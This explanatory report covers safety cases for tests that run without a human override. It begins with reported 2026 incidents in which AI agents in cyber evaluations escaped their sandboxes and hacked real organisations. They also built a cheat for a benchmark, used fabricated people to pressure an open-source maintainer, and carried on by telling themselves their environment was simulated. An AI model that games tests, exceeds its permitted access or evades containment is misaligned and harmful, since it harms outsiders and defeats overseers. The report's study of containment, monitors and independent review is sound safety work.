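OpenAI was testing AI agents with ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures whether a model can find a software flaw and develop a working attack. The agents were supposed to have no internet access, but they got round this restriction from 8 July, according to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently because they expected to find answers to the test there. They ran code in 41 places on its live service and downloaded four private code repositories. They also misused an account at an organisation that OpenAI didn't name and an application belonging to a customer of the hosting company Modal. Most of this activity came from an unreleased research model, but OpenAI's commercial model GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face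 incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the two models as comparable in scale.

OpenAI invited three outside investigators, two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour. They worked at the company's premises for six days and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). According to Greenblatt's summary (2026), about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes communicated through a message board that nobody had authorised. Within four hours they had developed a cheat that worked throughout ExploitGym, and they then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept it. The leak also undermined the test itself, since a score obtained by cheating doesn't measure the ability to find flaws.

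People could have stopped the agents much earlier, but a shutdown only works as a fallback if the person who can use it thinks the situation is serious enough. On 27 June, an alert led OpenAI's staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were misusing shared software, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, staff found that agents had taken control of that software as administrators. They took it offline and made repairs, and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. The agents were back on the internet the next day.

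Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that some of the early signals could have led to a faster response. But there is no independent account of the weeks before the breach, because OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

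Anthropic tested whether its Claude models could break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions stated that there was no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that ran the test environment, had left a connection open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that agents broke into the systems of three real organisations in six of the 141,006 runs reviewed. That is about one run in 23,500, but a low rate gives little reassurance when evaluators carry out so many runs.

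In the case Anthropic considered most serious for those affected, agents attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target and got into a database holding several hundred rows of its data. In another, the model Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour, including one at a security company. The sandbox was meant to provide all four protections, but the open connection removed the limits on exposure and let the agents reach outsiders. Some effects were also hard to reverse. Anthropic later found that one agent had probably deleted a real user's account.

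That assessment also revealed a fourth incident, from January 2026. The agent had accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task with the command provided for this, but the command didn't work because of another configuration mistake. The agent tried to give up seven more times during the run, but it also looked for other routes and broke into a real organisation's system. Anthropic found this incident only in August, about seven months later. Rep. Casar's office, in a letter from the US Congress, had already criticised the company for taking about three months to detect an April incident, the earliest known at the time.

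AISI was comparing a new simulated network with an existing one as tests of models' hacking ability. Unlike the companies, it had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under conditions similar to a human attacker's. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Only the intended targets were simulated, and nothing adequately limited the agents' contact with anyone else online.

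In the worst incident, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented people to pressure a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and a member of the public who suspected some of the code was malicious opened it only in a secure environment. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but preventing harm depended partly on outsiders who didn't know they were in a test.

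The actions occurred in ten of 122 runs (8%), but the rate differed widely between models. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. These percentages are a poor guide to how either model would behave elsewhere. The runs weren't fully independent, because later agents found and used things an earlier one had left online, and most of the actions came from a single sustained effort.

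### Impossible tasks and false beliefs

Broken or very difficult tasks played a part in all three cases. No model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and OpenAI found that these tasks, 22% of the total, made up 93% of those discussed on the message board. Some of Anthropic's agents couldn't reach their targets. In several of AISI's runs, faulty instructions made it seem impossible to solve the task within the rules. An agent that keeps trying after it has exhausted the permitted routes is more likely to try a forbidden one, so a broken task can make a failure of containment more likely. But broken tasks can't be the whole explanation, because some of AISI's agents went beyond their task even when they had what they needed to solve it properly.

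The evaluators disagree less about this than about what the agents understood. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning the models' tendency to act as their developers intend. The models had been told that everything was simulated, and they repeatedly wrote this in their reasoning. Anthropic was also somewhat encouraged that its newest research model stopped when it recognised a real company.

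Anthropic largely withdrew this account in a later assessment. Researchers restarted the models from points in the recorded runs and changed the evidence they saw. Mythos 5 continued its attack when the researchers made it clearer that the environment was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When they restarted the research model just after it had recognised the real company, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of the repetitions, so its good behaviour in the original run may have been luck. But when they gave this model a clear way to abandon a broken task without penalty, it did so every time within four turns of discovering that its target was down.

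This evidence suggests that the open connection was not the only cause. A sealed sandbox would have prevented the incidents, as Anthropic says, but the models also interpreted evidence in ways that allowed them to continue. A test boundary offers little protection if it depends on an agent recognising where it is and the agent's reasoning favours the answer that lets it finish the task.

### What the evaluators had reason to switch off

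All three organisations had switched off some of the safeguards that normally accompany the models, including classifiers, which detect and block dangerous requests or actions. They had good reason to, because a classifier can hide a model's abilities just as a safety driver hides a car's mistakes. Someone who steals the model or finds a way round the classifier could still use those abilities. Evaluators also need to know what the model can do to decide which safeguards it needs.

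In later preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its normal safeguards, the instructions and software that accompany its commercial coding agent, reduced agents' tendency to attack systems outside the task to less than 1% of its previous level. This supports the evaluators' claim that safeguards change what a test measures. It also means that the agents were much more dangerous in the test than customers' agents would have been, so the test needed a stronger boundary than ordinary use does.

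Anthropic makes the same point when it argues for testing without safeguards, which it calls "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". This condition is right, and it suggests judging each protection separately, as with the ones disabled at Chernobyl, by whether it interferes with the measurement. Classifiers do, so there is a case for switching them off. A sealed network doesn't interfere with a test that uses only simulated targets, and neither does a monitor that watches for actions outside the permitted task, provided it leaves permitted actions alone.

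Deciding whether to allow internet access is more difficult. A real attacker has it, and a model that can look things up may perform better. But AISI's agents needed it to download tools, which they could have done without permission to contact strangers. AISI acknowledges that it accepted the risk of this access with earlier models and didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

### How testing practice changed

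Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations in July, and by 31 August it had resumed them under new rules. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks the outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to do the following:

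- Run tests in a hardened sandbox with no internet access by default, and check the isolation before every evaluation.
- Ask the model itself to try to escape first, under close supervision and preferably inside a second sandbox.
- Confirm that each task can be solved.
- State what is out of bounds as an instruction ("You should not access the internet") rather than as a fact that may be wrong.
- Monitor each run as it happens, and end it if the agent leaves the permitted task.

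Anthropic also built a run-time monitor for its own tests that blocks an attempted escape before the action takes effect. This is much better than reading the records months later. However, Anthropic's experiments exposed a weakness in some of its newer monitors, which read a model's written reasoning afterwards to look for sabotage or recklessness. These would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's mistaken conclusion that the environment was simulated. The live monitors caught the behaviour reliably.

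OpenAI has put two separate layers of network isolation around its riskier tests and has barred them from reaching the internet even indirectly. If staff receive a severe alert and can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false, they are now expected to pause the activity, which reverses the assumption behind the decision of 27 June. The company is also developing a way to end a test automatically if nobody responds. OpenAI says its present monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI designed the monitoring with knowledge of the attack, and staff had already received alerts in June and July.

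AISI now requires evaluators to justify internet access in each case, and it is adding live monitoring and checks that tasks can be solved. It published an update on its security changes and the work remaining on 1 October, and an analysis of why Mythos 5 behaved as it did on 23 October. It has also shown that evaluators can study this behaviour while putting fewer people at risk. In September, it reported that OpenAI's newer model GPT-6 Astra attacked software suppliers without authorisation more often than the company's earlier models, but this time the attacks took place in simulations.

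Simulation restores the protection that the July tests lost, but is less realistic. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, that model took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. The newer models did this only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated, so it is unclear how often they would have done the same on the real internet. Measuring that directly would mean removing the protection again.

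## What a safety case must show when nobody can take over

A developer who leaves out an override should be able to explain in writing why the remaining protections are enough. Engineers in the nuclear, rail and aerospace industries do this with a safety case. When a test operator is aboard, part of the argument can be that the operator will intervene. Without an override, the developer needs to replace that claim with others and give evidence for each.

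### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into three parts. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the car will stop before it leaves the test area". Evidence, such as a test result, establishes facts. The argument explains why the evidence is a reason to believe the claim. Engineers usually break a broad claim into narrower ones until they can support each with a test or an analysis.

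A defeater is a reason why a claim may be false or why the evidence may not support it. For example, Uber relied on its operator in Tempe to take over if the software failed. In a safety case, the claim would be that she will do so in time, and the evidence would be her training and earlier trips. The argument is that a trained person who has done a job without trouble will do it again. One defeater that her training record can't rule out is that she may be looking at her phone. Another is that she may see the hazard without realising that she has to act, as some of the drivers in Volvo's experiments did.

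Engineers can deal with a defeater by changing the design, finding evidence against it or narrowing the claim. If they can't do any of these, they have to record it as a remaining risk, and someone with the authority to accept that risk has to do so.

### What UL 4600 and SACE ask for

UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), the third edition of the UL 4600 standard, covers the safety argument for vehicles that can drive themselves. This edition added driverless trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). The standard assumes that nobody supervises the driving or is expected to intervene. It doesn't cover how attentively a person monitors the vehicle or how well they take control. A company therefore can't use UL 4600 to argue that a car is safe because a safety driver will catch its mistakes.

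The vehicle's part in a handover is generally within scope, so if the vehicle is supposed to give up control in some situation, the developer has to show that it does so correctly and at the right time. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* makes the same distinction for cars that drive themselves only some of the time, stating that the standard covers the functions that don't involve the driver.

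UL refers to the "item" instead of the vehicle because safety may also depend on infrastructure, services and support processes. A developer's description of a fallback should therefore cover whatever the fallback depends on. Waymo's cars, for example, sometimes needed remote staff to confirm that they could cross a dark junction, so the safety case should include the staff, their workload and the mobile network. UL describes its requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient, and it expects design teams to add hazards to its lists.

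The University of York's *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of machines, including ships, excavators and insulin pumps. Its safety argument starts from the claim that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. The argument then has one part for operation inside the operating limits and another for operation outside them.

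Within the limits, engineers list hazardous scenarios and show that the design deals with each one. A scenario combines what the machine is doing, the state of its surroundings and a decision. For example, a car approaches a roundabout, a cyclist on the roundabout is to the car's right, and the car enters.

Outside the limits, engineers have to show that the machine can detect when it is leaving them, that it stays safe during the transition and that it has a "minimum risk strategy" for what to do next. Detecting the limit can be difficult. A farm robot that is allowed to work in rain but not in snow has to distinguish sleet from snow. A car may have no direct measurement of the quantity that defines the limit. Hawkins and colleagues describe one that uses the fast setting of its automatic wipers as a sign that rainfall is nearing the permitted maximum. This is acceptable because the wipers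 speed up before the rain reaches the limit, which leaves a margin for error.

SACE allows a minimum risk strategy to include handing control to a person "where it is possible", but it warns of problems besides poor monitoring. In one experiment, drivers needed around 35 seconds to stabilise a car's steering after taking over. People also lose skills they rarely use. They may misunderstand what the machine is doing and override it when it is behaving safely, and it may be unclear whether the person or the machine is in control. A developer who chooses a human fallback therefore has to provide evidence about the person as well as the machine.

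Instead of stopping, a system can continue to operate within tighter limits, which SACE calls a reduced operating domain. If a passenger shuttle loses its long-range sensors, for example, the AI can keep driving at low speed, using the short-range sensors, until it reaches a safe place for passengers to get out.

SACE leaves others to define "sufficiently safe". When Britain's Law Commission asked the public whether a driverless car should be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who causes no accidents, or safer than the average driver, no option won a majority. SACE also covers only engineers' work before deployment. That is a serious gap for anyone planning a test, because the decision to stop has to be made while the machine is running.

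Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, also from York, add in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) that SACE encourages testing in simulation but gives little guidance on how to do it. They also explain that developers have more to prove when no qualified person can respond to an unusual situation, because they have to argue that the system will handle all the conditions they anticipate by itself.

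### A safety case for one test

Suppose a company wants to test a small driverless delivery vehicle, with nobody aboard, on a fixed loop through a business park. It will drive 10,000 miles in daylight and dry weather at no more than 15 mph. Staff in a control room can stop it, but they can't steer it or reverse its decisions, so the test has a shutdown but no manual override.

The main claim is that the test exposes people in the park to an acceptable risk. Seven narrower claims support it.

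| Claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Operating limits: the vehicle stays on the loop, under 15 mph, in dry daylight | Tests of the speed limiter and rain sensor | Rain starts halfway round |
| Detection of failure: a run-time monitor notices faults and obstacles early enough | Deliberate faults and measured detection distances | The sensors can't see a glass barrier |
| Independent fallback: a separate controller can brake when the AI has failed | Trials in which the AI crashes or gives wrong commands | Both controllers depend on the same laser sensor |
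| Reachable safe state: the vehicle can stop anywhere on the loop and stay there | A survey of the loop and brake tests on its slopes | It blocks the fire engines' access road |
| Limited exposure: a failure can reach few people, and only at low speed | Pedestrian counts and a rule of one vehicle at a time | A trade fair fills the park with visitors |
| Criteria for ending the test: staff know in advance which events end it | Written thresholds and a rehearsal with false alarms | Some events never reach the log |
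| Authority to end the test: a named engineer can stop it without asking anyone | A duty rota and unannounced drills | The radio link fails |

In the safety case, claims about detection, the fallback and the safe state replace the claim that an operator will intervene. The monitor detects the problem and the fallback responds to it. Engineers do most of the understanding and deciding before the test, when they write the rules that trigger the fallback. The developer also has to show that the vehicle will be safe where it stops, which an operator would otherwise judge on the spot.

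The stopping formula determines how far away the monitor must detect people. At 15 mph (6.7 m/s), with a delay of half a second and braking at 6 m/s², the vehicle needs about 7.1 metres to stop. If an unexpected shower halves the braking, it needs 10.8 metres. A monitor that reliably detects people at 12 metres leaves enough room to stop in both cases, which resolves the braking part of the defeater about rain.

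The fallback would not prevent a collision if someone stepped out from behind a parked van 5 metres ahead. Even on a dry road, the vehicle would hit them at about 5 m/s (11 mph). The safety case must state this and rely on the low speed, the small number of pedestrians and perhaps a rule against parking along the loop. These conditions reduce how often the vehicle needs the fallback and how much harm it causes if the fallback fails, but they do not replace the operator.

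An operator also notices when the test as a whole is going badly. Without an operator, this depends on the criteria for ending the test. Some should be based on a single event, such as any contact with a person. Others can use a rate. Suppose the company expects the fallback to act ten times per 1,000 miles, and pauses the test if it acts 20 or more times in a 1,000-mile stage. If the expected rate is right and the events are independent, chance will cause a pause in about one stage in 300. If the true rate is twice as high, the company will pause the test in about half of the stages, and almost certainly at least once in the full 10,000 miles.

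These criteria are useful only if somebody acts on them, as OpenAI showed when it decided to let its test run continue after the alert of 27 June. The safety case should name the person who can end the test, specify what happens if that person is unsure, and require someone else's agreement before a restart. The vehicle should also stop by itself when it loses its radio link, because the engineer can then no longer stop it remotely.

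Hawkins and colleagues point out that the people who judge a risk acceptable are often not the ones who bear it. In this test, the company's engineers would accept a risk to office workers walking to lunch. Under SACE, developers should document and communicate their basis for accepting that risk.

### How many miles without a failure

If a system fails at a constant rate p per mile, the chance that it completes n miles without a failure is about e^(−pn). This falls to 5% when pn is about 3, so after n miles without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the rate is

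p ≤ 3/n

A million failure-free miles support an upper bound of 3 failures per million miles. If the failure rate were any higher, engineers would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures in that distance.

This bound applies to the system that engineers tested. If an operator was aboard, they tested the AI and the operator together. By the formula for hidden failures, an operator who prevents a share c of failures leaves only λ(1 − c) for the engineers to see, so the bound on the AI alone is weaker:

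λ ≤ 3/(n(1 − c))

With a million miles and c = 0.9, the bound rises from 3 to 30 failures per million miles. In a 10,000-mile test without an operator, the company should then allow for an average of up to 0.3 failures instead of 0.03. At these bounds, the chance of at least one failure rises from 3% to 26%.

The cautious estimate of c depends on what the developer wants to prove. It is cautious to assume that the operator misses many failures when arguing that a test with an operator is safe, but very few when using the results to justify removing the operator, because every failure the operator prevented is missing from the record. At c = 0.95, the bound doubles to 60 per million. A company that credits its safety drivers with preventing many failures in the first safety case can't assume in the second that they prevented few. It can recover some of the missing evidence by replaying their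 interventions in simulation, though how other people would have reacted remains uncertain.

Road tests must cover a very long distance to support a claim about rare events. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known calculation, which came from the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation. US drivers had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that it was at least as safe, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality, a distance found by dividing 3 by that rate.

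Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles now come close to RAND's figure, which once seemed to put such proof out of reach before deployment. But Waymo accumulated most of those miles by deploying the cars. RAND's calculation also assumes that the vehicle and its driving conditions stay the same, while Waymo has updated its software and moved into new cities.

Zhao and colleagues warn that a falling rate of disengagements cannot replace these miles, because operators may be missing more moments when they should step in.

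A fallback is easier to test than a whole vehicle, because engineers can trigger it as often as they like. Suppose the delivery vehicle needs its fallback 100 times in 10,000 miles. If engineers stage 9,000 failures and the fallback handles them all, the upper bound on its failure rate is one in 3,000, so the company should expect at most 0.033 unhandled failures during the test. Supporting the same figure by driving would take 900,000 failure-free miles.

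The shorter route works only if the staged failures resemble the real ones. Cruise's staff had dismissed the kind of collision that their fallback failed to handle, so 9,000 trials of the situations they took seriously might not have exposed the problem.

### Using what engineers know before the first mile

The 3/n rule leaves out what engineers learned from design reviews, simulations and tests of individual parts. Bayesian inference can include this knowledge. Assessors start by assigning a probability to each possible failure rate, and update these probabilities as results arrive. The starting probabilities are called the prior. But few people can justify a complete prior, and the answer depends heavily on it when there are no failures.

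In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only what they can defend, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is below this target". Infinitely many priors are consistent with that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the final claim.

Zhao and colleagues apply this to RAND's problem. Suppose the assessor is 90% confident, before any road testing, that the cars are at least 100 times safer than human drivers. With no fatalities, the least favourable prior puts the good cars exactly at that target and the bad ones just above the human rate, where they are hardest to tell from good ones. The calculation then has four steps:

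- The assessor starts with odds of 0.9 to 0.1, or 9 to 1, that the cars are good.
- A confidence of 95% requires odds of 19 to 1, so the test has to multiply the odds by 19/9, or about 2.11.
- Driving n miles without a fatality multiplies them by e^(n(p − ε)), where p is the human rate and ε is the target.
- Solving for n gives 69 million miles.

If the assessor is only 10% confident at the start, the odds are 1 to 9 and the test has to multiply them by 171. That takes 476 million miles, far more than RAND's 275 million. The assessor's judgement before the first mile thus changes the required distance almost sevenfold. For less demanding claims, the distances are manageable. Zhao and colleagues consider offshore rig inspection robots with a claim of fewer than one failure per 1,000 miles and a target of one per 10,000. A prior confidence of 90% reduces the requirement from about 3,000 failure-free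 miles to fewer than 1,000.

A safety case that uses this method has to justify its starting confidence as carefully as its count of miles driven. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) suggests basing that confidence on simple safety subsystems, such as one that only brings the car to a stop. Engineers can verify these with established methods and check how often similar systems, verified in similar ways, later proved fault-free. Successful simulations can add to the confidence.

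In a test without an override, the safety case relies on the engineered fallback to handle the AI's failures and to give assessors a reason, before the test begins, to expect few accidents. If the fallback and the AI share a cause of failure that engineers have overlooked, both parts of the argument are weaker.

The method also prevents a kind of overconfidence. If the assessor's only prior belief is about a target of one failure in 10,000 miles, no amount of failure-free driving can support a stricter claim. The assessor would need separate grounds for believing that a lower rate is possible.

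### Earning permission in stages

Developers commonly start with a small test and expand it if nothing goes wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini worked out when this is justified and called the process confidence bootstrapping. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe it as a staged deployment with a conservative estimate of the chance of completing each stage without a failure. The estimate covers only a limited future period, so the developer can start without proving that the system will be safe for its whole life.

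A simple example shows how short, limited operation can justify more. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a system has no fault that could cause a certain kind of accident. If it does have such a fault, it fails at an unknown rate x per mile. After n miles without a failure, the chance of completing another m miles without one is

(0.9 + 0.1(1 − x)^(n+m)) / (0.9 + 0.1(1 − x)^n)

Nobody knows x, so the cautious approach is to use the value that makes this chance as low as possible. If x were high, the fault would probably have shown up already. If x were very low, it would be unlikely to cause a failure soon. The worst value is somewhere between, and it gives these results:

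| Length of the next stage | Lowest chance of no failure |
|---|---|
| A tenth of the miles already driven | 99.6% |
| The same as the miles already driven | 97.4% |
| Ten times the miles already driven | 92.7% |

After 1,000 failure-free miles, the company can drive another 1,000 with a risk of failure of at most 2.6%. If those are also failure-free, the same limit applies to the next 2,000. Driving 10,000 more miles straight after the first 1,000 would raise the limit to 7.3%.

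Before the first mile, the chance of failure could be as high as 10%, because no driving has ruled out a high failure rate. Bootstrapping therefore can't justify a dangerous first stage. The developer has to start where a failure would do little harm, such as on a closed track with dummies, and the track must be similar enough to the next setting for the results to apply there. A failure would also disprove the belief that the system had no such fault, so permission for the next stage should lapse until engineers have found the cause and made a new safety argument.

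### When earlier evidence carries over

Each stage usually changes something, such as the route, the season or the software. Developers tend either to count all the earlier miles as if nothing had changed or to discard them. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) describes a method for giving those miles partial weight when there is reason to believe the new setting is no worse than the old.

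The example is a driverless vehicle that moves from winter to summer operation in the same city, with the same software. Difficult conditions make up 14% of the winter scenarios and 9% of the summer ones, so the assessor is 90% confident that summer operation is at least as safe as winter operation. The assessor starts with 80% confidence that the vehicle fails in fewer than one scenario in 10,000, and wants to claim that it fails in fewer than one in 1,000.

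In a worked example with assumed confidences, 200 failure-free summer scenarios and no winter evidence give 84.4% confidence in the claim. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to 89.9%. Those winter scenarios can replace only about 120 summer ones, and further winter driving adds less and less because the assessor's doubts about the comparison remain. The ratio of roughly eight to one isn't a general rule, but the example shows why a company should be careful about presenting its total mileage as evidence for a new city.

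Removing the operator is also a change of setting, but usually one for the worse, so the method doesn't apply directly. The same problem arises when a vehicle moves from quiet suburbs to a crowded city centre. A developer reusing supervised miles must first correct for the operators' interventions. A major software update needs its own comparison, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave such updates to future work. Zhao and colleagues had earlier extended the conservative method to new vehicle versions and new environments.

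Records are also less useful when they lack detail. Salako and Muhammad study a run-time monitor that can err by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. In one invented log of 50,000 decisions, it makes two mistakes of each kind. If the log records only the total of four errors, the assessor can't tell how many were missed dangers. Salako and Muhammad show that claims based on such data can still be too optimistic even when the assessor makes a cautious assumption about the missing details.

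The total is also a poor measure of how well the monitor detects danger. If only 40 of the 50,000 decisions involved a real danger and the monitor missed two, it would have missed one danger in 20, despite being right more than 99.99% of the time overall. The detection claim for the delivery vehicle therefore needs a log that separates missed dangers from unnecessary interventions. When the monitor intervenes, engineers also need a counterfactual simulation to judge whether the intervention was necessary, so the simulation's uncertainty becomes part of the safety case.

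### Confirmation bias and independent challenge

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has argued that safety cases invite confirmation bias. People asked to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. The document's format can make this worse, because a neat hierarchy of claims seems convincing even when nobody has looked hard for missing claims.

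The standard example of a failed safety case is that of the Nimrod XV230, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. The safety case should have identified the fire hazard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, the Nimrod Review (2009), found that the people responsible for it had treated it largely as paperwork and had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. A long record of hours or miles shows that accidents have been rare, but not why, and it can discourage people from looking for a fault that has not yet caused one.

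Defenders of safety cases reply that the problem is a lack of challenge. A written argument at least gives outsiders something specific to attack. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, followed Leveson's advice and set out to show that a system was not safe to deploy. They reviewed Google DeepMind's published argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. Six reviewers each worked on it about a day a week for three months.

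Their finding on human oversight is the most relevant here, because DeepMind's argument also relied on people to intervene. DeepMind claimed that employees under its normal oversight couldn't cause severe harm. It inferred that, to cause such harm, an AI under similar oversight would need to be as good at hiding its actions as the most skilled people. The reviewers found no adequate description of what this oversight involved in practice. They also thought the comparison with employees was weak, because AI systems can act faster and on a larger scale, make the same mistake in many places at once and produce more work than people can check. The people checking may also be tired of alerts, short of time or too ready to trust the machine.

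The reviewers gave counterexamples that involved no AI and no concealment. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million, and its ordinary controls failed to prevent this. The example undermines the general claim that normal oversight prevents severe harm, though it doesn't show that DeepMind's model was dangerous. DeepMind had listed related doubts itself, and the reviewers couldn't tell whether it had used the safety case to make a real decision or had published it only as research. Still, a safety case for an AI agent shouldn't rely on normal oversight to prevent severe harm without describing who checks what, and how quickly.

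Independent review can also fall short. Haddon-Cave criticised the defence company QinetiQ, the independent adviser on the Nimrod's safety case, for failing to do the job properly. DeepMind's reviewers had only limited contact with the company and had to fill in missing information themselves. Reviewers need access to the evidence, enough time to examine it and a way to delay the test if they aren't satisfied. For the delivery vehicle, the company could ask an outside engineer to try to disprove each of the seven claims, and could make the first drive conditional on the result.

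### Safety cases for AI training

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases for training frontier models, the most capable AI models. This would apply the method before deployment, when developers know least about a model. Lee and colleagues explain that this is difficult because traditional safety cases depend on a precise specification and well-understood parts, whereas developers discover many of an AI model's abilities only after training it. The model's behaviour can also change with its instructions or with further training, and there may be no agreed correct answer to test it against.

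A safety case for training would therefore have to focus mainly on the conditions of the training run, rather than on what the finished model will be able to do. The seven claims for the delivery vehicle can be adapted to do this. Operating limits would describe the tools and networks that the model can reach. Detection would depend on monitors that work while the model is acting. The criteria for ending the run should include signs that the model has become capable enough to defeat the limits or the monitors, because the evidence that they work would then be out of date.

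Training has a safe state that a car on a busy road lacks, because engineers can pause a run and keep a copy of the model. But pausing doesn't undo what an agent has already done outside the test environment, such as publishing malicious software. The safety case therefore needs stronger evidence that the agent will stay inside that environment than that staff can stop the run.

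## What regulators accept in place of a human override

No US federal safety standard requires a car to let a person take over from its automated driving system. The standards do require equipment for a human driver, such as a brake pedal. Waymo's robotaxis are modified Jaguars that still have their pedals, so they meet this requirement even with nobody inside. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, builds a vehicle with no pedals or steering wheel, so it needed a federal approval that Waymo's current fleet does not need, according to Transport Topics' *Amazon’s Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis*.

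The road-safety regulator NHTSA announced the approval on 30 July 2026. The approval's conditions are a detailed example of what a regulator can ask for when nobody in a vehicle can intervene.

### From a demonstration to paid rides

Zoox first self-certified that its vehicle met the federal standards. NHTSA investigated and held that the standards required hand and foot controls, wipers and mirrors. When Zoox requested a demonstration exemption in June 2025, it maintained that it had certified the vehicle in good faith but acknowledged NHTSA's position.

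NHTSA (2025) granted that exemption on 4 August 2025, on condition that Zoox remove or cover any statement that the vehicles complied. It also closed the investigation. Between 2016 and 2024 the agency had exempted 347 imported automated vehicles, but Zoox's were the first American-built ones to receive a demonstration exemption.

Zoox's exemption allowed free rides in parts of San Francisco, Foster City and the Las Vegas area. Nobody from Zoox had to be aboard, but a trained remote assistant had to be on duty and attentive at all times, ready to make each vehicle stop, stay stopped or pull over. Staff also had to be available to go to any vehicle and move it to safety. They could drive a vehicle remotely only for short jobs such as recovering it, so nobody had direct control of the steering or brakes during an ordinary trip.

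A remote assistant can't prevent most sudden collisions. Someone could plausibly take three seconds to notice a problem on a screen and send a command, and in that time a car at 45 mph, the highest speed NHTSA allowed, travels about 60 metres. The connection can also fail. Zoox had to report any loss longer than 15 seconds, and a car at that speed travels about 300 metres in that time. Remote staff are more useful for keeping a car still after a collision, but only if the car waits for them, which the Cruise robotaxi didn't do.

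NHTSA also limited how many people a failure could affect. Zoox couldn't operate in heavy rain, fog or smoke, or in steady winds above 25 mph. It could run no more than 50 vehicles at once until it had reported on a full month of operation, supplied further safety figures and met the agency to discuss them.

On 22 August 2025, 18 days after receiving this exemption, Zoox petitioned for a commercial one. The petition and the legal test appear in the Federal Register's *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption From Various Requirements* (2026), and NHTSA (2026) describes the grant.

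| | Demonstration, 2025 | Commercial use, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal test | NHTSA's discretion to allow demonstrations | Overall safety at least equal to a compliant vehicle's, and consistency with the public interest |
| Time to decide | About 2 months | About 11 months |
| Fares | None | Allowed, with state and local approval |
| Vehicles | Only those listed in the request, with 50 running at first | Up to 2,500 in each 12-month period |
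| End date | 4 August 2026 | 31 July 2028 |

Zoox can deploy the vehicles commercially but can't sell them to the public. It also needs permission from the states. Levin reported in *In A First, U.S. Clears Zoox's Steering Wheel-Free Robotaxis For Paid Rides* that California would require permits from both its Department of Motor Vehicles and its Public Utilities Commission. Zoox planned to charge its first fares in Las Vegas in August, but Autonomous Vehicle International later gave the date as September.

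### Replacing equipment and replacing a driver

Zoox asked for exemption from parts of eight federal standards, which cover windscreen defrosting, windscreen wiping, lamps, rear visibility, brakes, protection from impacts with the interior, window glass and protection of occupants in a crash. The brake standard is most directly connected with a manual override because it requires a pedal.

The company applied under a provision that required it to show that complying with the standards would prevent it from selling a vehicle at least as safe overall as a compliant one. Because the test concerns overall safety, a better feature in one part of the vehicle can make up for a missing feature in another.

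Engineers can test whether a replacement for the brake pedal works. The federal brake standard requires a car with cold brakes to stop from 100 km/h within 70 metres. If a computer sends the braking command and the car stops within that distance, removing the pedal hasn't weakened the brakes. But the test begins when the computer sends the command, so a car can pass even if its driving software recognises a pedestrian one second late, which at 100 km/h means travelling another 28 metres before braking.

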